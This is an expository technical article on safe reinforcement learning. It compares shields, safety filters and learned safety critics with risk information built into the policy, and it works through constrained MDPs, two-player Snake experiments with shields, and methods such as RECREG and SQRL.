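# Risk information inside the policy versus external safety critics, shields and filters in safe reinforcement learning

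## What safe reinforcement learning asks, and the two places where risk can act

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a task by trial and error while its designers try to limit the harm it does while learning. The agent may be a game-playing program, a robot arm, a drone or the controller of a car. Learning the task and limiting harm conflict because an agent finds out what an action does mostly by taking it, and some actions cause harm, such as breaking a drone.

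Designers can act on risk in two places. They can put something between the agent and the world that blocks or changes dangerous actions before they take effect, or they can leave the agent's actions alone and give its decision rule information about danger, hoping it learns to use that information. The usual complaints are that blocking makes agents timid or slow to learn, and that an agent given only information may crash anyway. How far either complaint is true varies a good deal from case to case.

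### The agent and what it learns

At each step of a reinforcement learning problem, the agent observes the current state (for a drone, say, its position, speed and tilt) and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, often with some randomness, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written $\pi(a|s)$ for the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. In current work the policy is usually a neural network.

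A run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the total reward that the agent collects in it. Theoretical work usually discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. In an example from Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so discounting favours the quicker route. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks only for the policy with the highest expected return.

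Most methods improve a policy by estimating the return it will earn. A value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows its policy, and a Q-function gives the expected return if the agent first takes a given action and then follows its policy. When a method trains both a policy and such an estimate, researchers call the policy the actor and the estimate the critic. A safety critic has the same form but estimates future failure instead of future reward.

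These estimates are all poor at the start, so the agent has to explore by trying actions without yet knowing how good they are. A common method is to usually take the action that looks best, but take a random action with some small probability. A random action is harmless in a board game but can wreck a physical robot.

Methods also differ in which experience they can learn from. On-policy methods, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), update the policy only with data that the current policy produced. Off-policy methods, such as Q-learning and soft actor-critic (SAC), can also use other data, including the agent's own earlier experience. According to OpenAI's teaching resource *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, on-policy methods need more experience but optimise performance directly and tend to be stable, while off-policy methods learn more from each step but can be brittle.

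### A limit on average, or a rule without exceptions

The standard way to write down a safety requirement is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process is the setting just described, plus the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a second signal, the cost, which marks unsafe events separately from the reward, and it puts a limit on that cost. In the form that Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, use, the cost $C(s)$ is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, and the problem is

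$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t\, C(s_t)\right] \le \beta$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected return, $H$ is the length of the episode, and $\beta$ is the total cost the designer will accept on average. Each unsafe event, or violation, adds to the sum.

The limit applies only to the average. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the constraint does not guarantee that any particular run stays under the limit. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and there is no discounting. A policy that avoids unsafe states in 99 episodes and spends ten steps in them in the hundredth averages 0.1 unsafe steps per episode, so it satisfies the constraint exactly. Discounting also gives an accident late in an episode less weight than an early one, which is hard to justify if the accident is a collision with a person.

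Whether any of this matters depends on what the cost stands for. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, accept the averaged limit for things like wear or battery charge, where a little excess now and then does no great harm. They reject it for catastrophic failures. Most earlier work sets a positive limit, for instance 25 in Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, and they argue that no such number makes sense where a single event is a disaster. Their rule is that the probability of ever incurring a cost must be zero:

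$$\Pr\left[\exists t:\; c(s_t) > 0\right] = 0$$

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), Oh, Nguyen and colleagues adopt the same kind of rule and point out that it is the limiting case of a CMDP with a budget of zero. Costs are never negative, so good runs cannot offset bad ones when the average must be zero. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an intermediate version in which the agent must stay within a safe set for the whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$, where the designer picks a small $\delta$.

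Sometimes no policy can meet the rule without exceptions. If a gust of wind can throw a drone into a wall from wherever it hovers, every policy fails. Oh and colleagues therefore assume that each episode starts in a set of states from which some policy can stay safe forever. Establishing that such a set exists requires knowledge of how the system moves.

### Outside the policy and inside it

An external gate stands between the policy and the environment. The policy proposes an action, the gate checks it, and the environment receives the executed action, which may be a different one. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort gates by what they do about an unsafe action:

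- Masking removes the unsafe actions from the menu before the policy chooses.
- Replacement lets the policy choose and then substitutes another action, for instance a random safe one or the output of a fail-safe controller.
- Projection substitutes the safe action closest to the proposal. This needs a measure of distance between actions, so it suits steering angles better than a list of game moves.

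The check often compares an action's risk with a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software that computes a risk for every action in every state of a model. The risk is the probability of eventually breaking the safety rule if the agent takes that action and afterwards behaves as safely as it can. An action passes if its risk is at or below the threshold, which is 0.05 in their sample code. If no action passes, the gate allows the least risky ones. This kind of gate is called a shield when it computes its probabilities from a formal model. Control theory has a similar device, the safety filter, which aims to change the proposed action as little as possible.

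The threshold in such a gate applies to each decision separately. An agent that takes an independent 5% risk of failure at each of ten successive steps passes the check every time but has about a 40% chance of failing overall.

A gate with a formal guarantee can err only by being too cautious. In the scheme of Krasowski and colleagues, the verification step may reject a safe action, but it never passes an unsafe one. The gate is over-cautious when it rejects safe actions because it cannot prove them safe. A permissive gate rejects few safe actions, and a perfect filter, for which Oh and colleagues prove that gating does not reduce final performance, rejects none. When a gate rejects too many, the agent can do only trivial things, and Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a car that stands at the side of the road forever. A learned safety critic has no such guarantee, so it can block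 safe actions and also let unsafe ones through.

In the other family, nothing overrides the agent, and risk enters through the policy's observations, objective or update rule. Mani and colleagues change the observations by adding to the state a learned forecast of how many steps away danger is. The Lagrangian method changes the objective by adding a penalty for cost above the limit $d$. In the notation of *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy maximises $J_r - \lambda(J_c - d)$ while the method adjusts the penalty weight $\lambda$. Wagner and colleagues change the update rule so that each training step aims to reduce expected cost by a set fraction of the achievable reduction and can use the remaining room to increase reward.

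A policy of this kind can still accept a small risk for a large gain. It also has to learn about danger largely by encountering it. Mani and colleagues concede that with deep networks it is typically impossible to guarantee that the agent never runs an unacceptable policy during training, and that without prior information the agent will probably violate the constraints while it explores.

Safe reinforcement learning methods can also be grouped in ways other than inside versus outside the policy. Krasowski and colleagues credit a 2015 survey by García and Fernández with the first grouping of the field, into methods that modify what the agent optimises and methods that modify how it explores. Extra observations fit neither group well, because they change exploration only through how the policy uses them.

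Many methods combine the two families. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the gate prevents an accident by stepping in, which discourages the policy from proposing the unsafe action again. Mani and colleagues also add their danger forecast to agents that already have a learned safety critic vetoing their actions. When the gate replaces an action, recording the executed action correctly identifies what produced the outcome, but violates the on-policy assumption that the current policy chose it. Krasowski and colleagues therefore advise training on the executed action only with off-policy methods.

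### Four measurements

A claim that a gate "works" or "hurts performance" can refer to any of four quantities, and a method may do well on one and badly on another.

Violations during training matter most when the agent learns on real hardware or among people, and the return is a poor measure of them. In one of Pranger and Könighofer's experiments, an agent crosses a small grid of slippery tiles next to lava, earning 1 for reaching the goal and losing 1 for sliding into the lava. Without a shield, the agent settled on a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. With shields set at risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, it had few violations. Wagner and colleagues deliberately don't count training violations. They assume that training happens in simulation, where a crash hurts nobody, and judge only the finished policy. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a good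 safety score in their tests doesn't show that the agent behaved safely while it learned.

Speed of learning is measured by how much experience the agent needs to reach a given level of return. A gate could plausibly speed learning up or slow it down. The agent doesn't learn what a blocked action would have done, but it has fewer actions to try, and fewer episodes end in an early crash. Pranger and Könighofer's shielded agents reached high reward early on the slippery grid. In a second task, where an opponent patrols the grid, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal while the unshielded one stayed at a low reward. These conditions favor a gate, because the software generates the shield's model directly from the definition of the environment, and few robots have such an exact model of the world they operate in.

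If the gate will stay on permanently, the return that matters is the final return with the gate in place. That return depends partly on whether the agent trained with the gate. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, so the policy experiences the interventions and learns tactics that avoid triggering them. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a shield added only at deployment, to a policy trained without it, keeps the system safe but may lower performance, because it forces the agent into safe but inferior actions in dangerous situations.

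The last quantity is how the finished policy behaves with the gate removed, and it can behave very badly. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained teams of simulated robots to reach their goals without hitting each other, using a safety filter to correct unsafe actions during training. With the filter removed, a policy trained with SAC collided in 98% of episodes. The filter had hidden the consequences of the policy's bad proposals and kept near-collisions out of the training data, so the policy had no practice at getting out of them.

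The information and computing time that a filter needs are still good reasons to remove it. For twenty robots, Gadipudi and colleagues' filter needs the state and proposed action of every robot and takes 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time available, whereas the policy alone takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot. They therefore trained the policy to imitate the filter in artificially generated near-collision states. Policies that observed only their local surroundings then had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without a filter, but versions that observed the whole scene collided in 7% to 8% of episodes in the most crowded setting. This training mostly works, but the policy can still choose an unsafe action, and there is no longer a filter to check it.

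### Two routes

In an invented example, an agent must choose between a short route and a detour. The short route gives a reward of 10 if the agent gets through and −50 if it crashes, and the true chance of a crash is 1%. Its expected reward is $0.99 \times 10 - 0.01 \times 50 = 9.4$. The detour has no risk and gives a reward of 6.

Suppose a safety critic estimates the risk of the short route at 6%, and the gate's threshold is 5%. The gate blocks the short route, so the agent takes the detour every time, never crashes, and earns 3.4 less per episode than it could. If the critic learns from the agent's own trips, the mistake also tends to last, because the agent no longer takes the short route and so collects no new data that would bring the estimate down from 6% to 1%.

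If there is no gate and the policy instead receives the same wrong estimate as an extra observation, the agent can try the short route, learn that its average return is about 9.4, and settle on it despite the estimate. The agent will then crash about once per 100 tries on that route, both during training and afterwards.

The agent may not settle there. Roughly one agent in ten will crash at least once in its first ten tries. An agent that crashes once averages 4 over those tries, which looks worse than the detour. If it stops exploring at that point, it will stay on the detour permanently. Mani and colleagues attribute much over-conservative behaviour to early bad experiences like this, which can happen without a gate.

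If the true risk is 10%, the expected return of the short route is only $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$. The detour is then the better choice, so blocking the short route loses no reward. An agent without a gate would have to learn this by trying the short route and crashing about once in every ten tries.

At a crash risk of $p$, the short route has an expected reward of $10 - 60p$, which equals the detour's 6 when $p$ is about 6.7%. The 5% threshold is therefore a little stricter than the rewards alone would justify. For example, a route with a true risk of 6% has an expected reward of 6.4, but the gate would block it even if the critic estimated the risk perfectly. Better estimates recover only part of the reward lost to gating, and the rest depends on where the designer sets the threshold.

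The example also shows why a policy trained with a gate can go wrong without it. If the gate replaces the short route with the detour after the policy has chosen, both proposals earn 6, so training doesn't teach the policy to prefer either. Without the gate, the agent may well take the short route, whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

Whether the missing 3.4 is a loss depends on the safety rule. At a true risk of 1%, a CMDP that allows an average of 0.05 crashes per episode permits the short route every time. One that allows 0.005 permits it in half of all episodes, for an average return of 7.7. A rule that the agent must never crash forbids the short route whether the risk is 1% or 10%, so under that rule blocking it was correct, even though the gate's risk estimate was six times too high.

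## A computed shield in a two-player Snake game

The critic in the invented example overestimated the risk of the short route sixfold. A shield computes risk from a model of the environment, so it can avoid this kind of error if the model is accurate. One group of experiments, in a version of the computer game Snake, compares agents trained with and without a shield and tests each agent both with and without one.

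### From a worst-case game to a probability

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves systems correct. Building the shield requires a safety rule, written in a logic that can express statements about time, and a coarse model, without probabilities, of what the environment might do next. An algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move, and finds the states from which the agent can keep the rule forever. The shield permits an action only if every possible outcome is one of those states.

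One of their examples is a water tank that must stay below 100 litres and never run dry. While the inflow valve is open, 1 to 2 litres enter per second and 0 to 1 litres flow out. Once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield forbids opening it above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres while nothing flows out. A gate that checked only the next second would still allow the valve to open at 97 litres, and the tank could overflow in the second after that.

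Alshiekh and colleagues prove that this shield blocks only the actions it must, given its model. After any blocked action, some environment consistent with the model would leave the agent unable to guarantee that it avoids a violation. The real environment may be much less dangerous, so a vague model produces an overly cautious shield.

They tested shields on grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game Seaquest. Shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in every test and usually learned faster, although the shield did not change the score in Seaquest. Penalties for corrected actions did not always help. In a grid world with a moving opponent, only one agent found the best path. It ranked three actions for the shield to choose from and received no penalty when the shield passed over an unsafe one. The shielded agents with penalties settled on worse paths.

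In a random environment, a worst-case shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. This may leave the agent few actions, and sometimes no policy satisfies the rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore adds probabilities to the model. Its shield computes a risk $v(a)$ for each action $a$, again assuming that the agent acts as safely as it can afterwards, and compares that risk with a threshold.

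The 5% threshold described earlier is absolute, meaning that it is the same in every state. Jansen and colleagues use a relative threshold $\delta$, between 0 and 1, which compares each action with the safest one available:

$$\delta \cdot v(a) \le \min_{a'} v(a')$$

At $\delta = 1$ only the safest actions pass, and at $\delta = 0$ every action does. At $\delta = 0.5$ the agent may take up to twice the lowest available risk. This relative threshold is more lenient than an absolute threshold of 5% when every action is dangerous. If the best option carries a 20% risk, the agent may choose one with 40%, whereas the absolute threshold would hold it to the safest action. The relative threshold is stricter when a low-risk action is available. If the lowest risk is 0.1%, it allows only 0.2%, while the absolute threshold still allows 5%. If some action has no risk, the relative threshold blocks every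 action that has any.

Jansen and colleagues warned that shielding can restrict exploration and lead to worse policies. But in their tests on Pac-Man and warehouse robots, shielded agents needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes to learn.

### The Snake experiments

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) applies this kind of shield to a two-player Snake game. Each player steers a snake through a maze of corridors. A player wins by being the first to eat all the apples of its own colour, or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes. If the two heads collide, the game is a tie.

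A snake can choose a direction only at crossings, so a program has time to compute the risk of each corridor at the next crossing while the snake travels towards it. The program uses a probabilistic model of how the other snake moves and counts only collisions within a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. Könighofer and colleagues limit the horizon because over unlimited time the probability of a violation is often 1 and errors in the model add up. The computation always took less than a second for horizons of up to 17 steps. Jansen and colleagues had computed their whole shield in advance, which took about six hours for a comparable map and a horizon of 10.

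The first agent was a simple Q-learner. With a shield, it never lost a game to a collision during training, and it then won 96 of 100 games with the shield still on. An agent trained without a shield won 54. The comparison favors the shield because the agent's input was the distance to the next apple, with no information about the other snake, so the unshielded agent could not learn to avoid it.

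The later agents are a fairer test. They used neural networks that observed the map, both snakes and the apples, and each trained for 270,000 steps. One had no shield, one had an ordinary shield with an absolute threshold of 0.01, and two had what Könighofer and colleagues call informed shields, with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.5. An informed shield also blocks actions, but whenever the agent reaches a state with blocked actions, the shield gives it a reward of −100 for each one. The agent can in principle learn that an action is bad without ever taking it.

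Könighofer and colleagues ran this comparison with two reward schemes. In the first, the snake earned 30 for each apple and 100 for winning by apples, lost 100 for a defeat or a tie, and got nothing for cutting off its opponent. It therefore played conservatively, keeping its distance and collecting apples. All three shielded versions earned more reward during training than the unshielded one.

Agents with the strict threshold of 0.01 received slightly less reward than the one with 0.5, because the shield kept the snake from an apple whenever reaching it carried a slight risk of collision. The other snake then had time to finish its own apples and win. The reward scheme subtracted 100 for any defeat, but the safety rule covered only collisions, so in guarding against collisions the shield made it more likely that the snake would lose the race for apples.

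The second scheme produced a reckless snake. It earned only 10 points for an apple but 100 for a win by any means, and it lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie. This encouraged the snake to get close to its opponent and cut it off. Again, every shielded version earned more than the unshielded one during training. Könighofer and colleagues then had each trained policy play 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one at threshold 0.01.

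| How the reckless snake trained | Wins, shield off | Average reward, shield off | Wins, shield on | Average reward, shield on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 78.13 | 913 | 95.97 |
| Shield, threshold 0.01 | 698 | 39.06 | 906 | 93.26 |
| Informed shield, threshold 0.01 | 776 | 60.28 | 919 | 97.50 |
| Informed shield, threshold 0.5 | 741 | 45.05 | 925 | 96.89 |

With the shield off, the snake that had trained without one won 172 more games than the snake that had trained with an ordinary shield. With the shield on, all four snakes won between 906 and 925 games. The standard error of each count is about 9 wins, so these differences are too small to rank the training methods. Adding a shield only at deployment can reduce performance, but here it raised the wins of the snake that had trained without one from 870 to 913.

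The choice of training method therefore made little difference to the finished policy for a snake that will always have its shield. The shield's benefit was that it made training safer and more rewarding. Training without a shield was clearly better for a snake that will have to play without one.

### Why the shielded snakes did not learn to avoid danger

A Q-learning agent estimates how good each action is and corrects the estimate according to what happens next. If an ordinary shield blocks a corridor, the agent never enters it and so never corrects its estimate for entering. That estimate then depends on the network's starting values and on what the agent has learned in similar positions. If similar corridors led to apples, the agent may rate the blocked one highly. This does no harm while the shield is on, but if the shield is removed, the snake enters the corridor.

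Alshiekh and colleagues had anticipated this. They noted that punishing the agent for each unsafe proposal does not guarantee that the final policy will avoid unsafe actions, and concluded that the shield has to stay on after training.

The Snake results support them. At the same threshold, penalties raised the reckless snake's unshielded wins from 698 to 776, still well short of 870. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty comes too early. An unshielded snake loses 100 when it hits something, and the connection is easy to learn. With an informed shield, the snake loses the 100 at a crossing, where the position may still look harmless, for a turn that might lead to a collision several steps later.

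The size of the penalty may be another problem. With a threshold of 0.01, a turn with a 2% risk of collision gets the same penalty of 100 as a turn into certain collision, although its expected penalty would be only about 2 if the agent lost 100 per crash. The agent therefore can't tell from the penalty which blocked actions are the most dangerous. It also never goes past the first step of a dangerous path, so it gets no practice at escaping. The simulated robots that collided in 98% of episodes without their filter also lacked this practice.

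A looser threshold avoids penalising nearly harmless turns but gives the agent fewer warnings. The informed shield with a threshold of 0.5 blocks a turn only if a collision is more likely than not. The conservative snake trained with it learned no more about safety than the one trained with an ordinary shield. A threshold of 0.01 considerably reduced the conservative snake's collisions when it played without a shield, but the snake that had trained without one still had fewer.

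These were small networks playing one game in 2022, but more recent work also shows that a shield can help during training. In the 2026 grid-world tests by Pranger and Könighofer, the patrolling opponent followed a fixed route, but the shield used a risk threshold of zero and a model in which the opponent could make any move to catch the agent. Even with this cautious shield, the agent outperformed the unshielded one. Their software currently works only on small grids like this one because it has to list every state of the model explicitly.

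### A conflict that no probabilistic shield can avoid

Small permitted risks add up over an episode, so a more sophisticated shield could track the risk the agent has already taken. But *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can both keep every policy within a probability limit and leave unchanged every policy that already respects it.

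Their proof uses an example in which the rule allows up to a 50% chance of disaster. A fair coin sends the agent to room A or room B, and each room has a safe exit and a fatal one. A policy that takes the fatal exit in only one of the rooms meets the rule, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to end in disaster. When the agent proposes the fatal exit in room A, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in room B. If the shield allows the fatal exit in both rooms, it allows the policy that always ends in disaster, but if it blocks that exit in either room, it interferes with a policy that met the rule.

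This conflict does not arise under a rule without exceptions. A later section covers a theorem about such rules, which shows that a perfect filter need not reduce performance. Under a rule that allows some risk, a safe shield may have to exclude some acceptable policies, but the agent loses return only if the best policy is among them.

Heck and colleagues found that shields differed widely in practice depending on what they assumed about the rest of the policy. A pessimistic shield assumes the policy will do the worst in situations that have not yet come up. It keeps to the limit, but in their tests it permitted the same actions as a worst-case shield. An optimistic shield assumes the policy will do the best in those situations. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, and its guarantee is weak. They also built a shield that starts out strict and permits more as it processes records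 of the agent's actions and the circumstances in which it took them. This shield never exceeds the limit and was much more permissive than the pessimistic one, but it can need very large records.

### Shields that learn their model

All these shields start from a known model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where the designer knows which states can follow which, but not how likely each transition is. Its method counts transitions while the agent learns and turns the counts into a range for each probability. Every 1,000 episodes, it computes a new shield. By default, the shield permits an action if the agent can then keep the risk of a violation in the next 100 steps to at most 5%.

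The shield can treat these ranges cautiously or optimistically. Suppose the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield uses the 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the 10% and permits it. The cautious shield has the same problem as the critic in the invented example. An action that the agent has rarely tried has a wide range, so the shield treats it as dangerous and blocks it. The range then stays wide because the agent gathers no new data on that action.

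This can keep the agent on a mediocre route. In a task where one aircraft has to avoid another, the agent found an imperfect route early on. Repeated use narrowed the ranges along that route, which made it look safer than anything untried. The shield then kept the agent on it, even though a safer route might exist. The cautious shield therefore did not reliably produce a safer policy, and the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes.

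Brorholt and colleagues' remedy is to let the agent ignore the shield when it explores. On 5% of steps, it takes a random action from the full list, including actions the shield would otherwise block. When they restricted these random actions to permitted ones, agents in two of the five tasks failed to find better routes. The remedy works, but the shield gives no protection on the random steps.

In a task called gravity, the agent earns rewards at a series of checkpoints near a gravity well that can drag it in. Brorholt and colleagues compared the learned shield with no shield and with an "oracle" shield computed from the true probabilities:

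| Gravity task | Reward of final policy | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Oracle shield | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Learned shield | 8.27 | 3.9% |

The unshielded agent had received penalties for crashing during training, but the rewards at the checkpoints outweighed them. The oracle shield reduced the agent's reward by 10.5 points and prevented nearly all the crashes. The learned shield reduced the reward by another 11.6 points but lowered the crash rate by only a further 0.6 percentage points. About half of the total loss therefore came from enforcing the safety rule, and the other half came from the learned shield's poor knowledge of the environment.

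The horizon matters as much as the model. In the crossroads task, the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives more reward but carries a risk that Brorholt and colleagues deliberately delayed. The unshielded agent took the risky road, earning a reward of 9.57 and committing a violation in 40.1% of episodes. With the default horizon of 100 steps, the shielded agent took the safe road and earned 5.12 with no violations. At every horizon they tried of 75 steps or fewer, it took the risky road and got the same results as the unshielded agent. In the gravity task, the change was gradual, from a reward of 24.61 with 47.1% of episodes unsafe at a horizon of 6 steps to a reward of 1.24 with 1.5% unsafe at 200 steps.

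### A permitted set that grows with the backup policy

The risk of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. If the environment's model is known, a shield can calculate the safest way to continue, but an agent without such a shield has to learn how to escape dangerous situations. Until it has learned this, many actions are riskier than they need to be.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) builds a shield around this idea. It trains a task policy, which pursues reward, and a backup policy, which only tries to avoid violations. The shield permits an action if taking it and then switching to the backup policy keeps the probability of a violation below a limit. It permits few actions while the backup policy is poor. As the backup policy improves, the permitted set grows towards the largest set that the limit allows. Goodall and Belardinelli contrast this with Recovery RL, an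 earlier method whose learned safety critic estimates risk for the task and recovery policies acting together. They argue that this causes unnecessary interventions, because a reckless task policy can make an action look dangerous even if a good backup policy could then avoid a violation.

RECREG controls the risk of the whole episode by giving each step its own limit and making the limits add up to the total. With a total of 5% over 100 steps, equal shares are 0.05% per step. The guarantee then holds whatever the task policy proposes, provided the shield checks the risks correctly. Goodall and Belardinelli find equal shares typically too cautious, so they also describe a version that subtracts only each action's immediate risk from the remaining total.

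When the shield rejects an action, the task policy's estimate for it moves towards zero. The proof that learning converges assumes that rewards are never negative, so zero is the lowest value any action can have. The zero target serves the same purpose as the informed shield's −100, but the designer does not have to choose a penalty. The shield stays on after training.

How strong the guarantee is depends on what the designer knows. If the transition probabilities are known, the limit holds from the first episode. If the agent has to estimate them, it holds only after the agent has tried every action in every state often enough, and the required number of visits grows with

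$$\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\right)^2 |S|$$

where $H$ is the horizon, $\epsilon'$ is the tolerated error and $|S|$ is the number of states. For a horizon of 10 and an error of 1%, that is a million visits times the number of states, before constants and a logarithmic factor. An agent with no prior model has no guarantee while it gathers those data. The method also assumes that every serious danger shows up within some finite horizon, and a designer who sets the horizon too short will miss dangers like the one in the crossroads task.

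Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with ProbShield, another method that needs the true probabilities. ProbShield divides the allowed risk among the possible next states. In theory this is better because it preserves the best policy under the overall limit, which RECREG's limits on single steps can exclude. RECREG nevertheless earned more reward in all four test tasks, for example 26.3 against 19.0 in a grid world called ColourBomb. They attribute this to ProbShield making the agent choose among far more complicated actions, which are harder to learn. In one task, MediaStreaming, some of RECREG's advantage may come from taking more risk. RECREG stayed safe in 95.1% of episodes (±0.9 points) and ProbShield in 99.0%, against a requirement of 96%.

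## Learned safety critics that veto actions

A shield needs a model that is hard to write for a walking robot or a robot hand that turns a cube, but it is easy to detect when the robot has fallen or the hand has dropped the cube. A safety critic, usually a neural network, learns from that signal to estimate how likely an action is to end in failure, and the gate rejects actions when the estimated probability is too high.

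### Learning the probability of failure

An early example is SQRL, short for safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, developed it for tasks in which a failure is easy to recognise but its causes are hard to list in advance. An indicator $I(s)$ is 1 if the agent has failed in state $s$ and 0 otherwise, and a failure ends the episode. The critic learns to satisfy the safety Bellman equation:

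$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the policy takes there. If the agent has already failed, the value is 1. Otherwise it is the average estimate for the next step, slightly discounted. After a fall, training first raises the estimate for the action just before it, and later updates carry the increase back to earlier actions.

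The discount lowers the critic's estimate of distant danger. With $\gamma_{\text{safe}} = 0.9$, an action that leads to certain failure 20 steps later has a value of only $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$, so a gate with a threshold of 0.2 would let it through. A shield with too short a horizon can also miss distant danger.

To choose an action, SQRL samples several from the policy, discards those with an estimated risk above the threshold, and picks among the rest, favouring those with higher probability under the policy. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, these fallback actions typically steadied the robot but limited the reward it could earn in the rest of the episode.

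The critic's estimates also depend on whose behaviour it learns from. If an untrained robot stands still near a ledge, then moves at random and falls, the data make standing still there look dangerous, although a competent robot could do it safely. SQRL therefore trains its critic on recent episodes in which the gate was active, so that the data show what happens when sensible behaviour follows a sensible action. While the critic is learning, SQRL also selects actions just under the threshold more often, because their outcomes give the most information about the boundary between safe and unsafe actions.

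SQRL trains the agent in two phases, first on an easier task in a setting where failures are acceptable, such as a simulator, and then on the real task with the critic vetoing risky actions. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the second phase stays within the risk limit, but only if the critic is exactly right, the data from the first phase cover every situation that comes up later, and every safe state has a safe action available.

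In one test, a four-legged robot that had practised running at 0.3 metres per second learned to run at 0.4 with a safety critic. It fell about 5% of the time, while an agent trained with SAC and no critic fell about three times as often. The robot with the critic also learned faster, because the SAC agent kept trying new behaviours that ended in early falls. In another test, an agent had to reach a goal beyond two lava pits separated by a narrow bridge. It walked around the pits when the critic's threshold was 0.05 and crossed the bridge when the threshold was 0.2.

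The gate was too cautious in the cube task. It led to fewer drops than any other method, but SAC without a gate performed better. The real task required larger rotations than the practice task, and the published algorithm does not update the critic in the second phase. If the critic overestimated the risk of large rotations, the error would remain throughout that phase. That would explain the result, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

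### Overestimating on purpose

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, drop the practice phase. Their agent starts with no knowledge of danger and has to fail a few times to learn about it. To keep the number of failures low, they train the critic to overestimate risk. If $y$ is the right-hand side of a Bellman equation like the one above and $D$ is the store of recorded experience, the critic minimises

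$$\alpha\left(-\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\; a \sim \pi}\left[Q_C(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}\left[Q_C(s,a)\right]\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\left(Q_C(s,a) - y\right)^2\right]$$

The first term raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose, the second lowers it for actions already in the data, and the last fits the estimates to the data. An action that the policy favours but has rarely taken therefore gets a higher risk estimate than it would from the data alone. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of this effect.

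The gate samples up to 100 actions and executes the one with the lowest estimated risk, whether or not it passes the threshold. The threshold changes during training:

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\left(\chi - \hat{V}_C\right)$$

where $\chi$ is the failure probability per episode that the designer accepts and $\hat{V}_C$ is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a limit of 3% and a recent failure rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent failure rate is above 3%, the threshold is negative. No probability can be that low, so every action fails the check and the gate always falls back on the least risky sample.

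Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove an upper bound on the failure probability of each new policy during training, which holds with high probability:

$$V_C^{\text{new}} \le \chi + \zeta + G - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{where } G = \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{2\delta}$$

Here $\zeta$ is the error from measuring the old policy's failure rate on limited data, and $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimate. The term $G$ accounts for the policy changing between rounds: $\delta$ limits the size of each change, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest effect of the change on risk in any state. Overestimation lowers the bound, which is the formal argument for a conservative critic.

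The bound is very loose at the settings used in the experiments, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$. The term $G$ is then about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$, and the only general limit the paper gives for $\epsilon_C$ is 2. In that worst case, the bound falls below $\chi$ only if $\Delta$ exceeds 28, but the critic's estimates are capped at 1. The bound is informative only if each policy update barely changes the risk. The proof also assumes that every executed action passes the gate, but the fallback violates this assumption early in training.

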